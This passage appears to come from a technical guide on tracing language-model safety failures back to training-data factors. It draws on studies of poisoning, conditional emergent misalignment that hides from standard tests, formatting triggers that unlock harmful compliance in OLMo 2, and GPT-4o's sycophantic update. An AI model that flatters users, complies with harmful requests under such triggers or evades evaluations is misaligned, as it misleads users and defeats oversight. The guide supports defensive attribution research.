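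- **Faithful:** if a model relies more on one feature than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair, with no ties.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, one possible model relies more on the first and another relies more on the second. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features higher, and a stable ranking has to put the same one higher for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

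The assumption often holds in practice. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 tree-based models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the seed. In 52 of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features changed order in more than a tenth of the models. Two measurements of tumour size, with a correlation of 0.98, each ranked above the other about half the time.

The argument carries over to data factors if "model" becomes "batch of training runs" and reliance becomes the estimated effect. Two batches of 24 runs may rank P and Q in opposite orders, so a complete ranking can't agree with both. A team investigating a failure wants the true effects, and each batch is only a noisy measurement of them, so the team loses nothing by giving up faithfulness in this sense.

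The coin-toss result also depends on the two features being interchangeable. If P adds 6 points and Q adds nothing, a ranking from the 40 old runs would put Q first only about 14% of the time, and every extra run with just one of the two factors would lower that figure. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that treats the two features differently, and Caraker and colleagues note that in causal discovery, a related problem, data from interventions can break the symmetry. The theorem rules out a trustworthy complete ranking from records in which two factors can't be told apart, but it allows answers with ties or intervals.

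They also claim, incorrectly, that the lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group at any correlation above zero. Zhao and Yu's results imply that, given enough data, the lasso keeps two correlated variables if both are active and neither is a copy of the other.

### Blaming a group instead of one factor

If the runs can't separate P from Q, we can conclude only that at least one of them is responsible. Several methods give this kind of answer.

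The group lasso replaces the penalty on individual coefficients with a penalty on each group:

λ × Σ √m × √(sum of squared coefficients in the group)

where the first sum runs over groups and m is the number of factors in a group. Within a group, this penalty behaves like the sphere in the geometric picture of the lasso and spreads the effect over the members. Between groups it behaves like the octahedron, so whole groups drop out. The team should form the groups from the table of runs before it looks at the failure rates, or it could draw the boundaries to suit the results.

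Knockoffs, the artificial copies that serve as controls, also have a group version. *Controlled Variable Selection from Summary Statistics Only?* (2024), which deals with genetic data, explains that when an active variable is highly correlated with an inactive one, it is hard to show that the active variable matters once the other is known, so ordinary knockoffs tend to select neither. Dai and Barber (2016), in *The knockoff filter for FDR control in group-sparse and multitask regression*, count true and false discoveries by group instead, and their method made substantially more discoveries while controlling the error rate. The groups have to be fairly distinct, though. *Robust Knockoffs for Controlling False Discoveries* (2022) applied the method to data about defaulted bonds, where it was expected to do worse than the alternatives because the groups were still correlated with one another.

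Group knockoffs don't help in an experiment as small as the worked example. The rule for the false discovery rate is the same, so at a 10% rate the team would have to blame at least ten groups or none. The copies are also random. *Refining Genetic Discoveries of Group Knockoffs via A Feature-level Filter* (2024) notes that different copies can lead to very different selections from the same data, or to no selections at all, particularly when there are few real effects. It proposes using several sets of copies at once.

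Neighbouring DNA variants are usually inherited together, so geneticists may find that a region affects a disease without knowing which variant in it is responsible. They often report a credible set, which is the smallest set of variants that contains the cause with a stated probability, such as 95%. To calculate it, they give each candidate variant a prior probability, update these probabilities using the data, and add variants to the set from most to least probable until the total reaches 95%.

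This works with very few runs. Suppose the developer with the 40 old runs knows that either P or Q adds 10 points, but not which, and considers them equally likely. The 38 runs in which the factors agree don't help, because both explanations predict the same failure rates. If the run with only P fails d points more often than the run with only Q, and the noise is normal, the odds in favour of P are

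e^(10d/σ²) to 1

With σ = 4 and d = 3, the odds are about 6.5 to 1, so P has a probability of 87% and the 95% credible set contains both factors. With d = 6, the odds are about 43 to 1, and the set contains only P. Unlike a group fixed in advance, the set shrinks as evidence arrives. However, the answer depends on the prior probabilities and on the assumption that exactly one of the factors is active.

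A team can also group factors on purpose. It could split the 40 factors in the worked example into 20 pairs, always switch both members of a pair together, and test all the pairs in a 24-run Plackett-Burman design with uncorrelated columns. The three causes would then lie in at most three pairs, leaving at most six factors to separate in later runs. As with any merged factor, the effects of a harmful member and a protective one could cancel out.

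Whether a team needs to separate the effects of two factors depends on how it plans to fix the failure. If both factors are easy to replace, the team can replace both without finding out which was harmful. If one of them is valuable data, the team needs at least one run with that factor and without the other.

### Causes that are enough on their own, and causes that need each other

Correlation is no longer a problem if every combination of P and Q occurs equally often, but each factor's average effect can still be a poor guide to what removing it would do. Suppose the failure rate is 4% without P and Q and 28% with both. The table shows three ways the factors could produce this increase.

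| | Either is enough | Effects add up | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither present | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Only P | 28% | 16% | 4% |
| Only Q | 28% | 16% | 4% |
| Both present | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Change from removing P from the full recipe | 0 | −12 | −24 |
| Change from adding P to a clean recipe | +24 | +12 | 0 |
| Main effect of P | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Interaction of P and Q | −12 | 0 | +12 |

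If either factor is enough, P's main effect is (28 + 28)/2 − (4 + 28)/2 = 12 points. If both are needed, it is (4 + 28)/2 − (4 + 4)/2 = 12 points. Q's main effect is the same as P's in each column, so only the interaction distinguishes the three situations. It is negative when either factor is enough and positive when both are needed.

Removing one factor at a time from the full recipe would mislead the team in each case. With redundant causes, neither removal changes the failure rate, so the team would wrongly conclude that neither factor matters. Lin and colleagues saw this when removing a random half of their 50 poisoned photos made no visible difference. The fan-fiction habit that survived filtering of the Dolci preference data may be another example, since the earlier fine-tuning data contained the same kind of material. When both factors are needed, each removal lowers the failure rate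 by 24 points, so the effects appear to add up to 48 points, twice the actual increase.

The right repair depends on how the factors combine. If either factor alone is enough to cause the failure, the team has to remove both. If their effects add up, removing one eliminates only that factor's share of the failure. If the failure requires both factors, removing either is enough, so the team can keep the more valuable dataset. Main effects alone are therefore not enough to choose a repair.

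The team can get a hint from a number it already has. An equation with only main effects would predict a failure rate of 34% for the full recipe if the causes are redundant, 28% if they add up, and 22% if they need each other. The measured rate is 28%, so a prediction well above it suggests redundancy and one well below it suggests that the factors work together. (Effects that came out too large by luck also push the prediction up.)

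The team can get a clearer answer from two more runs, one of the full recipe without P and one without Q. The average of the two failure rates should be about 28, 16 or 4%, depending on which of the three cases holds. Its standard error is 2.8 points, so adjacent cases are more than four standard errors apart.

Finding the factors gets harder as more of them are involved. If four factors can each cause the failure alone, one of them makes a difference only when the other three are absent. In a balanced design, that happens in one run in eight, so each main effect is 24/8 = 3 points. If all four are needed, the main effects are again 3 points, because each factor matters only when the other three are present. Including each factor in a quarter of the runs would raise the main effects to about 10 points if each factor is enough alone, but lower them to 0.4 if all four are needed. Including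 each in three quarters of the runs would do the reverse. A team that doesn't know which case it faces should include each factor in about half the runs.

### Changes that looked good separately

OpenAI may have run into a combined effect in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. It first gave one main cause, too much focus on short-term user feedback, in an explanation quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

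OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes a model update whose changes each looked beneficial alone but, in OpenAI's early assessment, may have made the model sycophantic when combined. OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately and then combines them into one model. This update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

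An interaction would explain the published facts, but so would a simpler account, equally well. Each change may have made the model more sycophantic by an amount too small to notice, and these effects may have added up. Four changes that add 3 percentage points each would raise a failure rate by 12 points, yet an experiment with 24 runs would probably miss any one of them. OpenAI also had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy at the time, so the separate tests could have missed even a large effect. Deciding between these explanations would require models trained with some of the changes and not others, all scored on the same sycophancy test, and OpenAI published no such comparison.

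### Data that hide a failure from the evaluation

A third kind of joint action involves the evaluation as well as the data. Adding harmless data to a harmful dataset can hide the failure from the test without removing it from the model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of ordinary helpful chat data and the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment. They varied the share of insecure code and used at least three seeds for each mixture.

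They then asked eight standard questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly. They asked each question both without a system prompt and with one that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

| Model | Share of insecure code | Standard questions | Same questions, answers as code |
|---|---|---|---|
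| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Suppose a team ran a factorial experiment in which the chat data were always present and insecure code was either absent or 20% of the mixture. On the standard questions, the main effect of the code in GPT-4o would be less than half a point, and the team would conclude that the code did not cause the failure. With the coding prompt, the effect would be about 22 points. If the team also varied the chat data, adding chat data would look like a very effective fix on the standard questions.

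The cue can also be a topic rather than a format. Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When they changed the boring road trip in one question to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

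Harmless data can also hide the problem when it comes later in training. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o first on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 chat examples. Misalignment fell almost to zero on the standard questions but was still 0.41% with the coding prompt. That rate is small, so later training removed most of the problem in this case, whereas mixing harmless data with the insecure code mainly concealed it.

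The same study casts doubt on one of the control datasets for insecure code, in which users ask for the flawed code for teaching. GPT-4.1 models trained on it looked harmless on the standard questions. When the questions included a similar note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of answers were misaligned on average, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. A team that used the teaching version as its "factor off" setting would therefore be comparing two harmful datasets.

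Increasing a harmful factor doesn't always increase failures. Averaged over the eight questions, misalignment with the coding prompt rose with the share of insecure code. On some questions, though, it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, and results from six seeds at each of three shares showed that this was more than noise. An effect measured at one share of the data may not hold at another, especially if the evaluation has only a few prompts.

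These problems take less compute to address than most others in attribution, because a finished model can be retested without another training run. For each suspected factor, the team can write a version of the evaluation whose prompts resemble that factor's examples in subject or format, and give it to all 24 models. The team can then fit a separate regression to the failure rates from each version. More regressions mean more chances to blame a harmless factor, so the threshold for blame has to be stricter.

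## Can cheaper evidence replace some of the training runs?

The team in the worked example can't do enough training runs to find all three causes reliably, so it may look for evidence that takes less compute. It can use an existing model to compute attribution scores, which estimate how much each training example contributed to the failure. It can also retrain proxy models, which are smaller or more briefly trained, in place of the real model. Neither substitute directly measures a main effect, which is how the real model changes when the data change.

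### Influence functions

Influence functions, which date from the statistics of the 1970s, estimate the effect of giving one training example slightly more weight. Training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss over n examples. If one example gets a small extra weight ε, the lowest point shifts, and calculus gives the rate:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient of the loss on that example, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse makes the shift larger in directions where the loss is nearly flat. To get from the parameters to a behaviour, such as the probability of an unsafe response, we multiply by the gradient b of that behaviour:

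influence = −b · H⁻¹g

Removing an example takes away its weight of 1/n, so the predicted change in the behaviour is −influence/n.

For example, suppose a model has a single parameter θ, predicts θ for everything, and has loss ½(θ − y)² on an example y. The best θ is the average of the data. H is 1 and g is θ − y, so the influence of y on the prediction is y − θ. With the data 2, 4 and 12, the average is 6 and the influence of the 12 is 6. The predicted change from removing the 12 is −6/3 = −2, but the average actually falls to 3, a change of −3. The formula underestimates the change because it describes a tiny change in weight, and removing one example of three is a large one. With 300 examples, the error would be negligible.

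To score a factor, the team adds up the influences of its examples. In the simple model, removing m of the n examples changes the prediction by n/(n − m) times what this sum implies. The sum is nearly right for a factor that covers 2% of the data, but for one that covers half, the true change is twice the sum. In a language model, the sum can overestimate or underestimate the change because examples interact. The 50 redundant poisoned photos that Lin and colleagues planted each had an influence close to zero, so adding up their scores would not have revealed the cause.

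The formula also assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss, which isn't true of language models. H has one row and one column for every parameter, so it is far too big to compute. Researchers usually approximate it with a method called EK-FAC, which uses much smaller matrices for each layer.

### Gradient similarity and activation scores

A common shortcut leaves H out and compares two gradients. If u is the gradient of the loss on an unsafe response and g the gradient on a training example, then

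gradient similarity = (u · g) / (|u| × |g|)

The result is 1 if training on the example would push the parameters in the same direction as training on the unsafe response, 0 if the two directions are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite.

Computing a gradient takes a backward pass through the model for every example. Activation scores need only a forward pass. For a preference pair, let a(response) be the model's average activation over the tokens of a response. Two differences then matter:

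v_pair = a(accepted response) − a(rejected response)

v_failure = a(unsafe response) − a(safe response)

The score is the cosine similarity of the two, calculated the same way as for gradients. It is high if the pair teaches the model to prefer responses that differ from their alternatives the way unsafe responses differ from safe ones.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, show how the two kinds of score are related. Their method uses the influence formula, but the behaviour is how far the model's activations point in a chosen direction v, such as one that represents "evil". If we ignore H and the way parameters affect activations, the formula reduces to approximately

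v · (a(training response) − a(model's own response))

This score compares the training response with what the model would have written anyway. Leaving out the last term gives v · a(training response), which is faster still but can be high for text that the model already produces and would learn little from. On 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, excluding the time to approximate H, while the two simpler scores took 142 and 57 seconds. Each simplification saves time but makes the score a less direct estimate of what would happen without the example.

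### A failure in OLMo 2

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports the most complete test of activation scores on ordinary training data. The test used OLMo 2, an open language model whose developer, Ai2, has published its data and intermediate checkpoints. The model's preference data consist of 378,341 pairs of responses. For each prompt, Ai2 collected responses from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. The highest-scoring response became the accepted one, and another response chosen at random became the rejected one.

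Xiao and Aranguri compared the model's responses to a sample of real user prompts before and after preference training, without starting from a known failure. They then calculated how similar each change in response was to each training pair in a sample. Clustering the results revealed several changes, such as more bold text and longer replies to greetings. One cluster contained harmful requests that the model refused before preference training but fulfilled afterward. In the matching training pairs, the accepted response was harmful and the rejected one was a refusal.

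Some of these failures occurred when the user added a harmless instruction, such as "no more than 50 words", to a harmful request that the 7-billion-parameter model refused without it. On 120 prompts of this kind, 7.63% of responses were harmful, compared with almost none before preference training. An evaluation that used only plain harmful requests would have missed the problem.

The researchers ranked all the training pairs separately by activation score, by gradient similarity, and by a language model's rating of how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. They then either removed the highest-ranked pairs or swapped their accepted and rejected labels, and repeated the preference training. The table shows the percentage of responses that were harmful afterwards.

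| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Gradient | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Activation | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Toxicity rating | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

With the activation ranking, removing 30,000 pairs reduced the rate by 63%, and switching their labels reduced it by 78%. The published error margins are mostly between 0.2 and 0.5 points, but they cover only the choice of prompts and not the variance between training runs, since Xiao and Aranguri report no repeated seeds.

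The random removals give a rough idea of that variance, because they should hardly change the recipe. Their rates and the original 7.63% have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so two single runs would typically differ by about 1 point. All nine runs with targeted removal had lower rates than all four of these runs, which is strong evidence that the rankings found pairs that affect the rate. The evidence on which ranking is best is much weaker. At 30,000 pairs, the activation score gave a rate only 0.75 points lower than the toxicity rating did, and at 3,000 pairs it did worse than both alternatives.

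The activation ranking does not account for all of the 78% reduction, because switching 30,000 labels at random also cut the rate, from 7.63% to 4.96%. This is probably because contradictory labels weaken everything the model learns from the preference data, including harmful compliance. The rate with the activation ranking was 67% lower than with random switching. Switching 30,000 labels also lowered scores on a maths benchmark from 72.5% to about 68%, whichever ranking the researchers used.

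Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with activations, $320 with gradients and $500 with toxicity ratings. The $30 doesn't include the cost of finding the direction used to compare the pairs. To find it, the researchers wrote 8,000 harmful prompts with the help of another model. They generated 100 responses to each prompt with and without the added instruction, both before and after preference training. A language model then rated all 3.2 million responses to find 150 suitable prompts. The gradient method also used these 150 prompts, but the toxicity ratings didn't need them.

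### From examples to factors

In the same study, Xiao and Aranguri turned scores for examples into scores for a factor, the language model that wrote the response. For each of the 20 models, they calculated the share of its accepted responses that fell in the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. The average share was 0.8%, but for InternLM-2.5-20B it was 1.9% by activation score. When they removed every pair with a response from the four models with the highest shares and trained again, the rate of harmful responses fell to 2.33%. Scoring each pair by its closest match among the 150 prompts, instead of their average, gave a slightly different four models, and removing their pairs brought the rate down to 1.17%.

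These results don't show whether the removed sources were worse than the ones that stayed. The toxicity ratings pointed to four models that were not on the activation list, and removing those lowered the rate to 3.03%. Harmful pairs may have come from many sources, in which case removing any large group of sources would help. The activation list also covered at least 99,000 pairs, over a quarter of the dataset, and the study includes no run that removes four sources with low scores.

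A team can add up or average the scores of a factor's examples, and the two methods can rank factors differently. A factor with 5,000 slightly harmful examples may have a larger total than one with 100 very harmful examples. The total better reflects the effect of switching off a factor, which removes or replaces all its examples. But it is useful only for ranking, since cosine similarities aren't measured in percentage points.

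Totals and averages can be informative even when the scores of single examples are poor. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,000 examples of insecure code with 6,000 of secure code. For a Qwen model with emergent misalignment, the paper scored each example by how similar its gradient was to the gradients of the model's harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The probability that a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one (the AUC) was 0.604 for this model and 0.865 for a Mistral model, compared with 0.5 by chance.

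If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.604 means the two averages differ by 0.37 standard deviations. With 1,000 examples in each group, the difference would be about eight times its standard error, so the averages would easily separate the two factors. But averaging reduces only random error. If a harmless factor scores high because its examples resemble the failure in topic or style, it will still score high however many examples the team includes.

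### What retraining says about the scores

Besides Kowal and colleagues and Reddy and colleagues, two groups applied attribution scores to emergent misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether some harmful examples matter more than others. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looks for the web documents behind the features that produce the failure.

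| Study | Models | Check by retraining | Comparison with harmfulness ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kowal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | Removed examples with high or low scores | None |
| Paulo and colleagues | Mainly OLMo 3 7B | Removed or kept examples by score, 12 runs per dataset | Ratings did worse when all the data were harmful |
| Reddy and colleagues | Qwen and Mistral coding fine-tunes | None for emergent misalignment; three seeds for jailbreaks | Ratings did worse on jailbreaks |
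| Vetter and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 27B | Added documents with high scores, one seed | None |

Paulo and colleagues ran the most careful check. They fine-tuned on 5,900 examples of bad advice about careers, cars or education, and repeated each experiment with four initialisations and three orders of the data. With the full set of career advice, 45% of responses were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples hardly changed this rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Training on only the most influential tenth of the data produced a rate about 40 percentage points higher than training on only the least influential tenth.

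Examples within a single harmful dataset can therefore differ greatly in influence, and even the least influential ones still caused some misalignment. But the researchers couldn't say what distinguishes the influential examples. A language model rated examples for properties such as wrongness, subtlety and overconfidence, and the ratings correlated only moderately with influence. A team in this position would have a ranking of examples but no factor it could describe, test in a designed experiment or ask its data supplier to avoid.

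Kowal and colleagues tried to solve this by summing influence over groups of examples that activate the same sparse-autoencoder feature. In one test, the model answered a prompt about revenge by recommending a weapon, and it mentioned identity checks and free speech law. Ordinary influence functions ranked features such as "legal terms" and "tax relief" highest, while their method, Concept Influence, ranked features about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime highest. Removing the examples with Concept Influence's top features and retraining also reduced misalignment more than using the ordinary ranking. The groups come with labels, so a team could use them directly as candidate factors.

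Concept Influence also did better than ordinary influence functions at scoring single examples in the paper's main experiments, where half of each dataset was harmful. The faster scores were competitive when the harmful data resembled the evaluation, as bad medical advice does. They were unreliable for wrong answers to maths problems, which look nothing like the questions used to test for misalignment. The faster scores are therefore weakest when the cause of a failure looks unrelated to it, which is when a developer most needs help.

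Vetter and colleagues showed that data can score highly without causing the failure. They identified 23 autoencoder features that produce misaligned responses when artificially strengthened, and ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activate each feature. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and sarcastic opinion pieces. Fine-tuning on a feature's top 1,000 documents strengthened that feature in 21 of 23 cases, so the scores did predict a change inside the model.

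To test the effect on behaviour, the researchers turned the documents for three features into clean prompt-and-response pairs. Training on these pairs produced at most 4.6% misaligned responses, and in that case about a third of all responses were incoherent. After training on new pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents, up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's responses were misaligned, compared with 4.0% for new pairs based on random documents at the same learning rate. The documents' content therefore had some effect, but only when rewritten into a form the originals didn't have. Vetter and colleagues call their attribution correlational. They tested the documents' effect in fine-tuning, which may differ from their effect in pretraining.

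### Would a harmfulness rating do as well?

A team could ask a language model which examples look harmful instead of using gradients or activations. In the OLMo 2 data, this worked about as well as the other rankings because many of the responsible pairs had an openly harmful accepted response.

WildGuard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, also worked when Paulo and colleagues mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice. It told the two apart with an AUC of 0.9998, against 0.917 for influence functions, and filtering by its scores changed the rate of misalignment about as much as filtering by influence functions did. In the dataset of only bad career advice, removing the fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference, because every example was harmful and the ratings could do little to separate them.

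Ratings can also fail when the responsible data look harmless. Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples in Tülu 3, a dataset of ordinary instructions and responses, by how similar their gradients were to those of unsafe responses. This took about an hour on eight H100 processors, because they used only the last four blocks of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and stored 64 numbers per layer. They removed the 20% of examples with the highest similarity scores and fine-tuned three other models. To test safety, they gave the models harmful requests, each with an added string of characters optimised to break the model's safeguards. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, averaged over three seeds.

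| Model | All data | Top 20% by harmfulness rating removed | Top 20% by gradient removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Gradient filtering removed 19% of one set of maths examples but only 8% of another, while filtering by harmfulness ratings removed about 15% of both. In one of these sets, the removed examples more often contained error messages from Python programs. A human would probably never have listed failed Python runs as a candidate cause of unsafe behaviour. Reddy and colleagues stress that this pattern is only suggestive, and propose testing the factor directly by removing just those examples and retraining.

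Rating the suspect data for harmfulness is a sensible first step when the data might openly show the failure. If the ratings reveal nothing, gradient scores can still suggest factors that nobody would have thought of.

### Forecasting a failure from the data

Attribution scores start from a model that has already failed. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines whether reading a dataset is enough to predict the failure before training. Its benchmark combines 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as sycophancy and deception. A forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a given failure.

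Leading language models did badly when asked directly for predictions, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65. The best method, which reached 0.80, had a language model inspect the dataset and rate how coherently the data push towards the failure in question and how strongly they push towards any misbehaviour. A logistic regression then combined these ratings with how often that failure had occurred in other experiments and how often the model failed before fine-tuning. The researchers fitted the regression on 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones, using datasets left out of the fitting.

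An AUC of 0.80 is useful for ranking but leaves many individual forecasts wrong. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, was 0.134. About 22% of the test cases were failures, so always forecasting 22% would score 0.17.

The method was less successful at choosing what to remove. Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to filter a set of ordinary conversations, and models trained on the filtered set gave fewer misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions than models trained on all the data. In open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, the benefit was within the margin of error. Removing a random set of the same size also gave mixed results, so part of the improvement may not have depended on which examples they removed.

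Such a forecast takes few enough resources that a team with 40 candidate factors could make one for every version of the data. The forecasts could also give the team reason to doubt a list that seems complete, for example if the forecast failure rate is high even with all 40 factors off.

Researchers can also score whole stages of training. Zhang, Du and colleagues estimate a stage's effect without retraining by tracking how its updates would have carried through the later stages, accounting for details such as the learning rate and momentum. They tested this on image classification and toxic text detection. A reliable stage score for a language model would save a lot of compute, because a team that knew the failure came from preference training could repeat only that stage. But the estimate has the same weakness as influence functions, since removing a whole stage is a very large change.

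### Proxy models

The team can replace the approximation with real training runs on a cheaper proxy model. Suppose a proxy run costs a fiftieth of a full run. For the price of one full run, the team could then complete the 44-run Plackett-Burman design for its 40 factors and have six proxy runs left for repeats. If the standard deviation between identical proxy runs is also 4 points, each main effect would have a standard error of 1.2 points.

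This error describes the effects in the proxy, which may differ from those in the real model. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 3 points. The total error is then

√(1.2² + 3²) ≈ 3.2 points

and no number of proxy runs can bring it below 3. Seven full runs on a single factor would be about as precise, since 2 × 4/√7 is also 3. Proxy runs are therefore a very cheap way to get a rough answer and can't provide a precise one.

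Developers routinely use small models to choose pretraining data. *Olmix* (2026), a framework for deciding how much of each source to include, trains small models on many mixtures and fits a regression that predicts performance from the mixture. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) examines when such comparisons hold for large models. Developers normally train all the small models with the same settings, and the paper reports that slight changes to those settings can reverse which dataset looks better. The best settings depend on the data, and developers will tune them for the full run. Training the small models with a lower learning rate largely solved the problem. Across 23 versions of the data, the ranking from small models then agreed closely with the ranking from large, tuned ones.

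These results concern loss and general ability, which can stay nearly the same while a safety failure changes a lot. When Xiao and Aranguri removed 30,000 pairs by activation score, harmful responses fell by 63%, but the maths score moved only from 72.5% to 72.9% and the instruction-following score from 70.9% to 71.7%, both within the margin of error. Ranking the datasets with and without those pairs by ability would therefore have missed the difference in safety.

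A proxy might still work if the team measured its failure rate instead, but the size of a failure often depends on the model. The formatting trigger produced harmful responses about 7% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and 25% in the 32-billion-parameter version. In experiments by Kowal and colleagues, a dataset that was half insecure code slightly raised the "evil" score of Qwen2.5-7B but did not raise that of Llama 3.1 8B, so a team using Llama as a proxy for Qwen would have wrongly ruled out the insecure code as a cause.

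In a broader test by Chen and colleagues, one baseline predicts a failure if it occurred in most of the other models fine-tuned on the same data. The forecaster that read the data did better than this baseline without seeing any model trained on that data.

Scores from another model have a similar limitation. Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores from two seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and some were negative for careers and education. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores usually worked, but less well than using OLMo's own. The Tülu 3 result is more encouraging because scores from a very small Qwen model improved the safety of Llama and Olmo. Perhaps scores from different models are more similar when they measure what weakens safeguards in general than when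 they measure which piece of bad advice does most harm.

The safest way to save compute is to keep the real model and repeat less of its training. Xiao and Aranguri did this by restarting from the checkpoint before preference training. The result is exact for factors that enter at that stage, apart from run-to-run variance, but it doesn't measure the effect of earlier data. If the team uses a smaller model instead, it can train models of both sizes on two or three versions of the data and check that the failure rates move in the same direction.

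### Several experiments in one run

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes ten experiments that share a single pretraining run of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, instead of using a separate run for each. Each experiment adds its own small set of texts to the training data and measures its own outcome, such as whether the model has memorised a passage or learned a fact. The experiments barely changed the model's overall performance. The researchers also tested whether the experiments affected one another, using extra training from checkpoints, and found the effect negligible.

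This works because every experiment has a separate outcome. In the worked example, 40 factors affect the same failure rate, so one run gives only one equation with 41 unknowns. The approach could help if each factor caused failures that could be measured separately. For example, if the team suspects bad medical advice and insecure code, it could include both in one run and measure failures on medical and coding questions separately. But a factor that causes failures everywhere, as in emergent misalignment, would raise both rates. All the outcomes in a run also come from the same random seed, so a single run can't show how much they would vary with another seed.

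### Merging models instead of retraining

Merging averages the parameters of models that started from the same checkpoint. *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging* (2024) uses merging to estimate the effect of many combinations of data. It trains one model on each part of the dataset, then averages the models for the parts in each combination. The merged model's loss on a test set correlates strongly with the loss of a model trained on the combined data.

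Merging models could greatly reduce the amount of training. With one short training run per factor, the 40 runs together would process no more data than one full run. The team could then merge the resulting models in any of the 2⁴⁰ combinations and test thousands of merged models, which would need evaluation but no further training. Correlated factors would no longer be a problem, since the team could choose the combinations freely.

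This evidence is also about loss, and there are reasons to expect worse results for safety. Averaging 20 models gives each one a twentieth of the weight, so a factor strong enough to cause a failure on its own may become too weak to show. If a failure occurs only when a model learns from two factors together, merging models trained on each factor separately may not reproduce it. Merging also leaves out the variation between full runs, which makes the results look more precise than they are. A team could check the method against runs it has to do anyway by merging models for the same 24 combinations and comparing the failure rates.

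### Shortening the list

A team can use scores and proxies to decide which factors to vary separately in the experiment, but neither can confirm a cause. A score can be high for data that don't cause the failure, as with the web documents, and a proxy can miss data that do.

Suppose the team combines attribution scores and proxy runs to rank its 40 factors, then keeps the top ten. It can then use the 12-run Plackett-Burman design with its mirror image, which has 11 columns and a standard error of 1.6 points for each main effect. Ten columns go to the selected factors, and the eleventh switches the other 30 on and off together.

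With 11 tests instead of 40, a Bonferroni correction at a 10% rate requires a p-value below 0.009, or an estimate at least 2.6 standard errors from zero. If the noise is known, the team would have an 86% chance of detecting factor C, compared with at most 74% when it tests all 40 factors. Choosing the ten factors this way, unlike choosing them with the lasso, keeps the p-values valid because the choice doesn't depend on the noise in the 24 new runs.

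The ranking will sometimes leave out a real cause. If it keeps each of the three causes in the top ten with a probability of 90%, and its mistakes are independent, it will keep all three only 73% of the time. The column for the other 30 factors protects against this. If the ranking has dropped C, those 30 factors will together add 6 points, and the team will have the same 86% chance of noticing, unless a protective factor in the group cancels the effect. If it does notice, it can look for the missing cause among those 30 in later runs.

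## How should a small budget be divided between searching and confirming?

If the team uses all 24 runs for the search and reports the factors with the largest estimated effects, those estimates will usually be too large. Correcting them requires runs that played no part in choosing the factors, but each run held back for this weakens the search.

### Why the search overstates effects

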